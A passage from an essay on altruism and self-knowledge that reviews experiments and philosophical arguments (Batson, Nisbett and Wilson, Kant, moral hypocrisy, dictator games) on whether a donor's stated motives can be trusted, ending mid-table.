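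Sober and Wilson argue that evolution probably produced ultimate desires for the welfare of others. They compare two psychological mechanisms that could make parents care for their children. A hedonistic parent ultimately wants only pleasure and the avoidance of pain, so she helps her child only if she believes helping will give her more pleasure than anything else she could do. A pluralistic parent wants pleasure too, but also has an ultimate desire for her child's welfare.

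Sober and Wilson compare a hedonist parent, who ultimately wants only her own pleasure and the avoidance of pain, with a pluralist, who also wants her child's welfare for its own sake. They see no important difference in whether each mechanism was available for natural selection to act on, or in how much energy it would use. But the pluralist would look after her child more reliably, because the hedonist will neglect her child whenever she comes to believe that something else would be more pleasant, and the pluralist has one less belief to get wrong. Natural selection should therefore have favoured the pluralist.

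The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that the hedonist's belief might be very hard to dislodge, because evolution may have given people some beliefs that they keep whatever the evidence. If one of these is that a parent will suffer terribly when her child does, a hedonist could be as dependable as a pluralist. The objection is good because Sober and Wilson's argument depends on the hedonist's beliefs being fragile. Even if they are right about parents, their argument gives little reason to think that the donor cared about other people's children.

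### Would you take the shocks?

The American social psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades testing for altruism in the laboratory. He uses "empathy" to mean feelings for someone in need, such as sympathy and tenderness, as distinct from personal distress, such as alarm and anxiety. According to his empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathy produces a desire to relieve the other person's need for its own sake. Batson and Shaw (1991) present this hypothesis in *Evidence for Altruism* as a challenge to psychologists' long-standing assumption that people benefit others only to benefit themselves.

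Many studies have found that people who feel more empathy help more. But Hobbes could accept this, since the more he pitied the beggar, the more it would have hurt him to see the man suffer. Batson's idea was to let people end their own discomfort by leaving. People who help only to stop feeling bad should help less when they can easily leave, while those who want the other person to be better off should still help, because leaving wouldn't achieve that.

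Batson and his colleagues tested this in a 1981 study. In the first experiment, 44 women studying introductory psychology each watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals as she worked on a task. It was a recording of an actor. Elaine was plainly uncomfortable, and after two trials she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

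To vary empathy, the researchers gave each participant a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, showing values and interests either very similar to the participant's own or very different. To vary the ease of escape, they told some participants that they could go home if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. The table gives the percentage of the eleven women in each group who agreed to take the shocks.

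| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Women who had little in common with Elaine mostly left if they could, as they would if they only wanted to stop feeling uncomfortable. Ten of the eleven who resembled her and were free to leave agreed to take her place. Batson expected this pattern from altruism, and his group found it again in experiments with different kinds of need and different ways of making escape easy. It disappeared in one later study in which they told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who felt a lot of empathy then tended to leave when they could. Their concern may still have been real, because someone can want to help a person for that person's sake and want even more to avoid painful shocks.

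But walking out of the room may not end the discomfort. If you left your mother in great distress, you would go on thinking about her. Participants who felt for Elaine may have expected the same, and taken the shocks to spare themselves the memory. In 2009 Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested this by also varying how easily participants thought they could put the person in need out of their minds. Participants who felt more empathy were still more likely to help, even when they expected to forget the person easily. So most people in these experiments do not seem to have helped in order to relieve their own discomfort, though Hobbes may well have given alms for that reason.

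### Shame, guilt and sadness

Participants might also have helped because they were afraid of looking callous. In a 1986 experiment, Batson's group gave students two notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student hoping to make a friend, and later invited them to spend time with her. Some students believed that the experimenter and Janet would both know if they refused. Others read the notes and replied using sealed envelopes, believing that nobody would find out. Students asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time than students asked to read objectively, even when their choice was secret.

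People can punish themselves in secret by feeling guilty. In 1988 Batson's group gave some participants an excuse for refusing to help by telling them that most people before them had said no. Those who felt little empathy helped less when given the excuse, while those who felt more empathy went on helping. An egoist could answer that an excuse doesn't relieve the guilt of someone who feels deeply for the victim. To meet this objection, the researchers also asked participants to name the colours of printed words while deciding whether to help, since people tend to be slower with words related to what they are thinking about. Among those who felt more empathy, the helpers were slower with words about the victim's need, but not with words about guilt or reward. This evidence is indirect, but it is hard to explain if they were thinking mainly about their own consciences.

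The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In 1987 he and his colleagues gave participants a dummy pill and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they would not expect helping to improve it. Those who felt empathy helped less, as Cialdini had predicted. Batson's group replied with experiments in which participants expected something else to cheer them up soon. Those who felt empathy still helped, even though they did not need to help to feel better.

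A 1990 study by John Dovidio and his colleagues is more persuasive than either, because it doesn't depend on what people believe about their future moods. A young woman had two problems, and the researchers led participants to feel empathy about one of them. If the participants had only wanted to feel less sad, helping with either problem should have been enough. But empathy made them more willing to help only with the problem they had been led to feel empathy about.

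### One person or two?

Cialdini later suggested that people who feel empathy partly stop distinguishing themselves from the other person. If you help someone because you see yourself in her, it's not clear that you are being altruistic. In three studies published in 1997, he and his colleagues showed participants seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and asked which pair best described their relationship with the person in need. They also asked how far participants would use the word "we" to describe themselves and that person. Cialdini's group concluded that this sense of oneness explained helping, and that empathy added nothing to the explanation.

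Batson's group found faults in the method and corrected them in two experiments, where empathy again led to helping. A simpler problem is that being similar to someone is different from being the same person. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, however much she will have changed by 70. Cialdini's results would support egoism only if participants believed that they *were* the person in need, and choosing a pair of overlapping circles is no evidence of that. The philosopher Joshua May remarks that somebody who thought he existed in two separate bodies would be delusional.

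### What the experiments leave open

Most of these experiments used few participants, and many well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate. William McAuliffe and his colleagues therefore ran a larger online study in 2018, with 680 participants and a plan registered in advance. It clearly confirmed that empathy is associated with helping. Egoists had never denied that link, however, and the evidence against them still comes from the smaller experiments on escape, secrecy and guilt.

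Batson tentatively concluded in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation could account for all the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that he hasn't excluded fear of divine punishment, which many participants might have believed in. Sealed envelopes hide a student's choice from Janet and the experimenter, but a student who expects God to punish her for ignoring lonely people still has a selfish reason to help in secret. *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 1989 study by Batson's group in which the helping associated with one kind of religious outlook was consistent with altruism, though the study couldn't exclude other explanations. Fear of God seems unlikely to account for all the results, but nobody has tested this properly.

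A bigger gap is that people may help for reasons that are neither egoistic nor altruistic. They might want to uphold a principle such as fairness. Batson knew of no clear evidence that anyone wants this for its own sake, and his later experiments on moral hypocrisy, in which people could flip a coin to assign tasks, gave him some reason to doubt it. People may also have an ultimate desire to follow the norms of their culture, including many that nobody would call moral principles. Or they may help without any ultimate desire, out of a habit they formed because others rewarded them for helping. If the donor comes from a family in which rich people pay for hospitals, she might have given because that is what her family does. She would not have acted from egoism, but she would still be wrong to say that she ultimately did it for the children.

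The Stanford Encyclopedia entry therefore holds that much work remains before anyone can say that altruism exists. That is right if the standard is proof. But the participants who took Elaine's place could have left, and a desire for her good explains their choice more simply than a different hidden gain in each experiment. It is reasonable to think that people sometimes act from altruism, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss the donor's statement just because it reports an altruistic motive.

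### Warm glow

Even a donor who does care about the children may enjoy giving. In 1990 the economist James Andreoni proposed a model of giving that includes this enjoyment, which he called "warm glow". Suppose a donor spends *x* on herself and gives *g* to the hospital, which receives *G* in total from all donors. A pure altruist in Andreoni's sense cares only about *x* and *G*, so economists write her satisfaction as *U*(*x*, *G*). She wants the hospital to have the money and doesn't mind who provides it. Someone who also gets a warm glow, whom Andreoni called an impure altruist, has satisfaction *U*(*x*, *G*, *g*), because her own gift matters to her separately.

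The two kinds of donor should react differently to taxes. Suppose a donor plans to give £1 million, and the government then takes an extra £100,000 from her in tax and spends it on the same ward. A pure altruist will cut her gift to £900,000, because the ward still receives £1 million and she still pays £1 million in total, as she wanted. An impure altruist will cut hers by less, since paying tax doesn't give her the same glow as giving. Studies have usually found that people cut their gifts by less than the extra tax. Some of them may not notice where their taxes go, but the results make it unlikely that most donors are pure altruists in this sense.

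It doesn't follow that their giving is self-interested. LaFollette (1988) observes in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism* that Mother Teresa enjoyed caring for the poor and would have been miserable directing corporate takeovers. Butler and Feinberg would say that she enjoyed the work because she cared about the poor. Enjoying the work would make it self-interested only if she did it for the enjoyment. Andreoni's *g* doesn't distinguish these cases. It shows that a donor values making the gift herself, but she might value this for the feeling, for the prestige, or because she thinks it is her duty. She might also just want to be the one who helps, and Stich and his colleagues think a desire like that is hard to classify as egoistic or altruistic.

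One way to separate these motives is to see how people feel when someone else helps. In another of the 1988 experiments, participants who felt empathy were about as pleased when the other person's need ended without their help as when they had ended it themselves. This suggests that they cared more about the person than about their own part in the rescue. The donor could similarly ask herself whether she would have been glad or disappointed to learn, on the morning of her gift, that another family had already paid for an equally good ward. Disappointment would suggest that she wanted to be the giver, though she might also have wanted the children to recover. But people can also be wrong about how they would react.

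## How accurately do people know why they acted?

Kant thought nobody could be certain of having acted from duty alone. Someone who makes a great sacrifice may examine herself closely and find no motive except duty that seems strong enough to explain it. Kant says in the *Groundwork* that she still can't rule out a hidden impulse of self-love as the real cause. Halper, in *Self-Knowledge and the Opacity Thesis in Kant's Doctrine of Virtue* (2023), quotes Kant's explanation that "we like to flatter ourselves by falsely attributing to ourselves a nobler motive". So even if the hospital donor gave because she thought it was her duty, Kant would say she could believe this but never be sure of it.

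Yet in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant tells people to know their own hearts, and calls this the first command of all duties to oneself. He also held that no one has a duty to do what they cannot do, so he seems to contradict himself. Scholars who try to resolve this disagree about how well Kant thought people could know their own motives.

Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, identifies two obstacles to self-knowledge in Kant's philosophy. First, Kant held that introspection, the direct awareness of one's own mental states, shows people only how their minds appear to them, and not the underlying character from which they act. The second obstacle is self-deception, which Ware considers the greater threat. His example is Oscar Wilde's Dorian Gray, who spares a girl from disgrace and feels sure that he has reformed. When Dorian looks at the portrait that shows the state of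 his soul, he realises that he acted from vanity, hypocrisy and curiosity.

Kant suggested that people could look at their conduct instead of looking inward. Someone who resolved to be better, and has behaved better for many years, may cautiously infer that the change was real. Ware objects that people have to interpret their own conduct and can flatter themselves in doing so. Dorian, for example, had a good deed to point to. Ware argues that people can at least know whether they have examined their conduct with due care. Halper doubts that this avoids the problem, because examining oneself honestly seems to be part of having a good character. If people could be sure they had examined themselves honestly, they would already have some of the evidence of their own goodness that Kant said was out of reach.

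Berg (2020), in *Kant on moral self-opacity*, denies that Kant thought it impossible to know that one acted from duty. She argues that acting from duty, for Kant, involves being conscious that the moral law is determining one's will. If people could never know this, it would make no sense to speak of acting from duty. Halper replies that a person can be conscious of a duty while acting without being conscious that the duty moves her. This seems right, since a man who pays a debt to avoid a lawsuit may also sincerely think that he ought to pay.

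Halper's own view is nearly the opposite of Berg's. He thinks Kant's doubt applies only to the belief that one has acted well, and that people can still know their failings. Halper says Kant states the doubt only about acts done from moral principle. Kant also had a special reason for it, since he thought that such acts have a cause outside the world of experience and that nobody can observe how such a cause works. Moral failure needs no such cause, so although people may deceive themselves about their failings, nothing makes those failings unknowable.

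This reading of Kant is plausible, but it overstates how well people know their worse motives. Someone who does what she knows to be wrong can be sure that she didn't do it from duty. If the act was right, however, it is as hard for her to tell that duty played no part in it as to tell that it did. The embarrassed donor made this kind of mistake when she thought she only wanted the tax relief.

People can also hide a failing from themselves by changing their minds about what they ought to do. Halper retells an example from the philosopher Emer O'Hagan. You see your colleague Ted trying to open his office door while balancing a pile of books and a mug of coffee. You notice that helping him would make you miss the lift, and you suddenly think that you have no duty to a man who would never go out of his way for you. If you examined yourself afterwards, you would not find any selfishness, because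 you would not think you had failed in any duty.

### Four pairs of stockings

Kant suspected people of flattering themselves about their motives, but people also wrongly explain choices that reflect neither well nor badly on them. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no ability to observe, through introspection, the processes behind their judgments and choices.

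In their best-known study, they pretended to run a consumer survey and asked passers-by to choose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. When the researchers asked why, people mentioned qualities such as softness or colour. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

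Nisbett and Wilson had to explain why people answer such questions so easily. If you ask someone how she remembered her mother's maiden name, she will probably say it just came to her. But if you ask why she likes a friend or took a job, she will have plenty to say. Nisbett and Wilson thought she gets these answers from common theories about behaviour. A shopper knows people usually choose stockings for their quality, so she assumes she did too. She will be right when the real influence was noticeable and seems a plausible cause, and wrong otherwise. Even when she is right, they argued, she has only applied a theory that happens to fit.

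They also reviewed experiments in which people's attitudes changed without their noticing. In 1970 Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely tended to move towards the view they had defended. Bem and McConnell then asked them what they had thought a week earlier, and they reported their new opinion as their old one. A donor could make the same mistake. She might give for the publicity, come to care about the patients through her visits to the ward, and then sincerely remember having cared about them all along.

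In another of these experiments, from 1969, Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and asked them to repeat it. They told some participants that the research was very important, and gave others little reason beyond the experimenter's curiosity. The second group learned faster and reacted less strongly to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. But they did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the researchers behind many such studies to ask how closely people's reports had matched their behaviour. Only three could still supply the figures, and all three correlations were close to zero.

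The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. With four pairs on the table, about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair even if position had made no difference. Some of the shoppers who denied that position influenced them were therefore probably correct, and the researchers couldn't tell which. The preference for the right may also not be general. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people preferred the middle item, among objects such as pens, chairs and chewing gum. This is a smaller problem, because a preference for the middle would be just as hard to explain for the people who had it.

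The shoppers' answers are also open to different interpretations. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) imagines three people who each say they chose the right-hand pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia chose it because she really believed it was the brightest, perhaps because its position made it stand out. Her explanation of her choice is accurate even though her belief about the stockings is false. Swati thinks the researchers want her to justify her choice, so she looks for something good about the stockings instead of trying to explain what caused her choice. Only Roberto is confabulating, meaning he sincerely gives an explanation with no proper basis. The stockings' position led him to choose them, and he came up with the brightness afterwards. Bortolotti thinks Roberto's case is the most typical, but the shoppers' answers alone don't show this.

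A more basic objection is that the study tests the wrong kind of knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might know by introspection that she compared the stockings and settled on one pair, but not what made her prefer it. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that people who ask "why?" usually want to know the cause. But the position of the stockings is not a motive. All three of Bortolotti's shoppers might have wanted a good pair of stockings, and could have said so truthfully, even though Roberto didn't know why this desire led him to one pair and not another.

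Another of Bortolotti's examples is closer to a mistake about motives. A company director hires Tim instead of Arya and says that Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience. But Arya performed just as well and had as much experience, and the director chose Tim because of a bias she doesn't know she has. The example is invented, but Bortolotti cites research showing that such biases affect hiring. An unconscious bias may not be a desire, so it may not count as a motive, but it does mean that the director's concern for merit, however sincere, can't fully explain her choice.

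### Defending a choice one never made

The shoppers had chosen the stockings they talked about, but people also explain choices they did not make. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, describes an experiment in which participants tasted two jams, picked one, then tasted it again and said why they had chosen it. Sometimes the researchers secretly gave them the jam they had rejected. More than half the time, participants didn't notice the swap and explained why they had preferred the jam they were now tasting. Psychologists call this "choice blindness".

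In 2012 the Swedish researchers Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. Participants marked on a paper survey how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current controversies. The researchers then secretly reversed two of the statements, so that the participants' marks now expressed the opposite view. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes before.

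These results don't show how often people misexplain the choices they really make. Someone who tastes the wrong jam may be describing what he likes about it now. If the two jams are almost equally good, he also has little reason to remember which he preferred. Moral opinions should matter more to people, but someone with no settled view on a question can argue honestly for either side. Participants may also have trusted the form over their memories, which is normally sensible because the answers on a form don't usually change. Others may have noticed the change and been too polite or embarrassed to mention it.

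The experiments show that a sincere and fluent explanation is not necessarily a memory of how someone chose. The people who defended reversed opinions could not have been remembering why they had marked them, because they had never marked them. In another study that Frith describes, experimenters secretly corrected some of the errors that skilled typists made and inserted others. The typists slowed down after their real errors, so some part of their minds had registered them. Yet many accepted the blame for the inserted errors and were unaware of the ones that the experimenters had corrected. They were judging their performance by what they saw on the screen. A donor who reads in the newspaper that compassion moved her might come to believe it in much the same way.

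### Choosing homes and films

To find out how often people explain their choices correctly, researchers need to know how people really made them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues inferred this from large numbers of choices. The paper reports five studies with 1,144 participants, and a separate group of experts predicted the results. In the first two studies, each participant made 100 choices, each between two imaginary rental homes described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third study used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose.

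Someone who keeps choosing the larger home, even when it has a worse kitchen, evidently cares more about size. The researchers used this idea to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each attribute. If a home scores *x*₁ to *x*₉ on the nine attributes, and a person gives them weights *w*₁ to *w*₉, the home's value to that person is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

and she should usually choose the home with the higher value. The researchers found the weights that best fitted each person's choices. They also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute that mattered. Morris and colleagues point out that studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone weighed up everything in full. Only 40 per cent of their own participants did so, which suggests that the older studies misjudged how well people understood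 their choices.

After making their choices, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The table gives the average correlation between the reported weights and the fitted ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It also gives the results for separately recruited observers.

| | All choosers | Choosers who used more than one attribute | Observers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
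| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | – |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

People were less accurate at reporting which shortcuts they had used. In the studies with homes, 35 and 36 per cent reported them correctly, and in the study with films, 47 per cent did. Guessing would have given about 17 per cent. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the experts expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior academics gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. But the experts were right about the shortcuts, predicting that 36 per cent of people would report them correctly.

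High accuracy does not by itself refute Nisbett and Wilson. They expected people to be right when the influences on a choice are noticeable and plausible, as the size of a home is. A participant could identify its influence without introspection, by reasoning that people like large homes or by recalling how often she picked the larger one.

Each observer saw all the choices that one of the original participants had made, and tried to work out the weights and method behind them. The observers knew as much as anyone else about why people rent homes, had the same record of behaviour to learn from and, unlike the choosers, were paid for accuracy. If people know their own choices only through common theories and observation, the observers should have done just as well as the choosers. They did worse, and the choosers' reported weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights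 for homes as the observers' estimates did, and five times as much for films.

People seem to know something about their choices that isn't available to a well-informed stranger. This knowledge could come from inference rather than introspection. A chooser might know from experience that she hates small rooms, and infer that size must have mattered to her. If so, people with more experience of renting homes should have given more accurate reports, and observers should have done better when they resembled the chooser in background. Morris and colleagues found neither pattern. They admit that this does not settle the matter, but introspection now looks like the better explanation. The observers were still somewhat accurate, though, so people could be inferring part of what they know about themselves.

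In a study by Morris and colleagues, participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The researchers also asked them how much they reflect on themselves and how well they think they understand themselves, but the answers did not reliably predict who would be accurate. A donor who prides herself on her self-knowledge may therefore be no better than anyone else at explaining why she gave.

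### From homes to hospital wards

People might be worse at explaining why they gave a gift than why they chose a home, partly because the table of attributes showed participants everything that could have influenced their choice. People rarely have such a list in daily life, and Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of influences nobody has pointed out. The researchers had also told participants from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

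A more serious difference is that participants had no reason to hide their preferences, even from themselves, since nobody thinks less of a person for wanting a large kitchen. Morris and colleagues say that people choosing between other people may want to stay ignorant of their biases, or may know about them and not want to reveal them. The same could be true of a donor who would be ashamed to have given for the sake of her reputation. Kant's worry about self-flattery is strongest in such cases, which the studies of homes and films did not test.

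The studies also measured only how much each attribute influenced people's choices. These weights measure people's motivating reasons but not their motives, the ultimate desires behind those reasons. Two people might both choose large homes and correctly report that size mattered, although one wanted room for her children and the other wanted to impress her friends.

Finally, the researchers needed 100 choices to estimate each person's weights, whereas most people pay for a hospital ward once, if at all. Even if the donor usually describes what she cares about accurately, this gift could be an exception. It would therefore be equally wrong to give her report the 0.80 that people scored for homes or to treat it as worthless because shoppers wrongly explained their choice of stockings.

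### Can people learn to notice more?

Morris (2025), the lead researcher on the studies of homes and films, suggests in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* that people might be able to learn to notice mental processes they overlook. The title refers to a famous experiment in which people busy with a demanding visual task failed to see a gorilla walk through the scene, though they could easily have seen it if they had been paying attention. Morris proposes that people miss some of their own mental processes for the same reason, and would become aware of them if they turned their attention inward.

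His proposal has limits. Nobody could observe in full detail how their brain retrieves a memory. But someone guessing how common murder is might notice that she is recalling examples and judging by how easily they come to mind. Similarly, a donor might notice herself picturing the opening ceremony just before she signs.

Morris says there is much indirect evidence for his hypothesis but very little direct evidence. Much of the indirect evidence comes from therapy and meditation. Cognitive behavioural therapists, for example, try to help patients notice automatic thoughts that affect their moods and choices, and patients often report thoughts they had been only dimly aware of. These reports give the hypothesis some support, but Nisbett and Wilson could reply that a patient who learns from her therapist that such thoughts cause distress has a new theory about behaviour, and may be applying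 it to herself.

A better test would be to train people and see whether their reports then match their choices more closely. Morris and colleagues suggest doing this with their own method, guiding participants to attend to how they are choosing. If the training made people's reports more accurate without giving them new theories about what influences choices, it would be good evidence that introspection can improve.

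Morris also allows that people might be briefly aware of a process and then forget it. If so, asking sooner would help, and the donor's account on the day she signed would be more reliable than the one she gives at the opening. But training seems more likely to help people who have overlooked a motive than people who would prefer not to find it. A donor who wants to think well of herself might attend carefully to her tender feelings about the children and become more confident in a mistaken account of her motives.

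### Should people stop confabulating?

Bortolotti thinks some philosophers exaggerate how much confabulation undermines people's authority about their own minds. Roberto knows which stockings he chose and that he likes them, and is wrong only about how he came to choose them. In her view, the main problem is that one unfounded explanation leads to further unfounded beliefs, such as Roberto's belief that one of four identical pairs is brighter than the others, or the director's belief that Arya lacks confidence.

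People who confabulate could say "I don't know" instead, but they don't realise that they don't know. Roberto has probably never heard of the effects of position, and might dismiss them as absurd if he had. The director's case is worse, because she might learn about unconscious bias at a training workshop and still refuse to believe it affects her, since she thinks of herself as fair.

Bortolotti also argues that confabulation has benefits. Her clearest examples involve people with serious memory problems. Laura, who has dementia, says she spent the morning at the office, when in fact she was in hospital. Her story preserves something true about the life she used to lead, and telling it keeps her in conversation with other people, who may also correct her. Bortolotti thinks everyday confabulation can help in a similar way. People who can explain their choices feel like competent and coherent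 agents, and people who see themselves this way tend to persevere and use information better.

The argument is more convincing for Laura than for Roberto, who would lose little by admitting that he had no idea why he picked those stockings. It may also apply to people who give themselves a better motive than they had. If the donor wrongly believes she gave for the children's sake, she may visit the ward to live up to her idea of herself, and come to care about the patients. The director's explanation is harder to defend, because she benefits by feeling fair while Arya loses the job. As long as the director believes she hires on merit, she also has no reason to check how she treats the next candidate.

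## How can others test what someone says about their motives?

The hospital donor may sincerely misjudge why she gave, but she can consult her own thoughts and memories. Other people have only what she says and does. They can still ask how likely she would have been to say or do the same thing from a different motive.

Probability theory has a rule for this. It uses odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 50 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule is

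posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are the ones a listener starts with, and the posterior odds are the ones she should hold once she has the evidence.

In this simplified example with invented figures, every donor is either altruistic or self-interested, and a listener initially thinks the two equally likely. Ninety-five per cent of altruistic donors say they gave for the children's sake, and so do 80 per cent of self-interested donors, some of whom believe it. The rest say they gave out of self-interest. After the publicity ends, 60 per cent of altruistic donors keep giving, but only 10 per cent of self-interested donors do.

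| What the donor does | Altruistic donors | Self-interested donors | Likelihood ratio | Chance that she is altruistic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims altruism | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Admits self-interest | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Claims altruism and keeps giving | 57% | 8% | 7.13 | 88% |
| Claims altruism and stops giving | 38% | 72% | 0.53 | 35% |

As before, her claim raises the listener's confidence that she is altruistic only slightly, from 50 to 54 per cent. An admission of self-interest would be better evidence, since altruistic donors seldom have a reason to make one. Her later conduct is the best evidence, because it costs her money and no longer brings her publicity.

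To get 88 per cent, the listener multiplies the ratio for the claim (1.19) by the ratio for continued giving (6). This is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group. Among both self-interested and altruistic donors, those who claim altruism must be exactly as likely to keep giving as those who don't. That may be false, because a self-interested donor who has told the newspapers how much she loves the children might keep paying to avoid looking like a hypocrite. If 30 per cent of such donors did this, the second ratio would fall from 6 to 2, and the chance that she is altruistic would be 70 per cent.

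The answer also depends on what the listener believed beforehand. A cynic who gave the donor a one in ten chance of being altruistic would reach only 44 per cent on the evidence that persuaded the first listener. And real donors often have both motives, or neither. Still, the calculation shows that a good test of motive needs to look for something that people with one motive do much more often than people with the other.

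### A coin behind closed doors

One such test gives people a chance to look fair without being fair. Batson's experiments on empathy supported the existence of altruism, but this test left him with a gloomier view of fairness. He and his colleagues asked each participant to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger they would never meet. One task earned tickets for a $30 raffle, and the other was dull and earned nothing. Participants decided alone and believed the stranger would not know that anyone had chosen.

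*In a Very Different Voice* (1997) reports that 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the better task when the researchers said nothing about morality, though only one of the 20 said afterwards that this was the moral choice. In a second study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 participants did, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. If everyone had followed the coin flip, a result this lopsided would occur in only about one in a hundred groups of ten. About five of the ten should have won the flip, so roughly four of the five who lost must have ignored the result.

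This test can reveal cheating in a group but not which participants cheated, since honest winners and cheats both end up with the raffle tickets. In a later study, the researchers identified individual cheats by secretly watching through a small window. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes how participants rated the morality of their own choice on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who flipped the coin and then cheated gave themselves an average of 5.56, compared with 3.89 for those who simply took the better task, although the cheats had treated the stranger no better.

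Batson's groups were small, and larger studies have found less cheating. Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, repeated the procedure with 161 students, using Batson's materials. Of the 81 who flipped the coin, 70 per cent took the better task. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three online studies in which participants could choose a five-minute or a twenty-minute arithmetic task. In the two studies where participants used their own coin, 68 and 69 per cent of those who chose to flip it reported a result that gave them the short task. These figures imply that about two in five of those who lost the flip cheated. That is half the rate in Batson's first group, but still too high to trust a person's word about a private coin flip.

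Dong and colleagues also made some participants feel morally superior, for instance by asking them to remember a time when others behaved badly and they did not. In the first two studies, this made people who strongly identified with moral values less likely to take the short task outright. But it did not make anyone who chose the randomizer less likely to cheat.

Batson concluded that many people want to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires, a motive he called moral hypocrisy. *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* reports four studies, with 320 participants, in which people would let a coin flip settle their payoffs only if they could fudge the result. This is hard to explain fully by the kinder view that people flipped the coin intending to obey it and gave in to temptation when they lost. In that case, they should have been equally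 willing to use a coin they could not manipulate. So at least some of them seem to have wanted the appearance of fairness from the start.

But as far as the participants knew, they had no audience to impress. May (2017), in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, argues that a person who cared nothing for morality would have skipped the coin and taken the raffle tickets. In May's view, people who justify themselves in private must care about acting in ways they can justify, which is a moral motive, though one that rationalization easily corrupts. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the participants were indifferent to morality, but it doesn't restore much confidence in the coin-flippers, because wanting to think of oneself as fair is different from wanting the stranger to have a fair chance. Some of them may also have suspected that they were being watched, as participants in the study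 with the window were.

May also relies on a finding about mirrors. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) investigated how people avoid comparing their behaviour with their own standards. When participants faced a mirror, which tends to make people more aware of themselves, the coin-flippers took the better task only half the time, as expected from a fair coin. Batson thought the mirror forced them to notice the gap between their behaviour and what they believed was right. But Defever tested this with no mirrors, one mirror and thirteen, and found that 68, 73 and 70 per cent of the coin-flippers took the better task. The mirror may have had no effect in the original study.

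Sie questions whether the participants did anything wrong. If two people helping a stranger pick up spilled groceries see an expensive bracelet at the same moment, it would be awkward for one of them to grab it. But if one arrives first and sees it alone, she has no duty to offer a share to whoever comes next. Sie thinks a participant who gets to assign the tasks might reasonably see himself as the one who arrived first. On this view, the researchers' remark about fairness led people to endorse a principle they would not normally accept in such a case.

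This defence works well for the participants who openly took the better task. It works less well for those who flipped the coin and ignored the result, because they chose a fair procedure and then only pretended to follow it. An observer who saw someone pick up the coin would have learned very little about that person's motive, since both fair-minded people and hypocrites do so.

### Paying to leave

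Economists test generosity with the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides a sum of money with an anonymous receiver who has to accept the result. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but a meta-analysis of more than 41,000 games, cited in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* (Caviola and Faulmüller, 2014), found that dictators give away 28 per cent on average. This doesn't necessarily mean that they care about the receiver.

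Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) tested this with a dictator game in *What you don't know won't hurt me*. Students at Carnegie Mellon University, acting as dictators, first decided how to divide $10 between themselves and a receiver. Before any receiver had heard about the game, the researchers offered each dictator $9 to leave it. If the dictator accepted, the receiver would get nothing and never learn there had been money to divide. A dictator who cared only about how much each person gets would have no reason to leave, because a selfish one could stay and keep $10, and a generous one could keep $9 and give the receiver $1.

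In a second study, the researchers repeated this game and added a private version in which the receiver never learned about the game, even if the dictator stayed, and received any gift as an unexplained extra payment for other work.

| | Dictators | Took $9 to leave |
|---|---:|---:|
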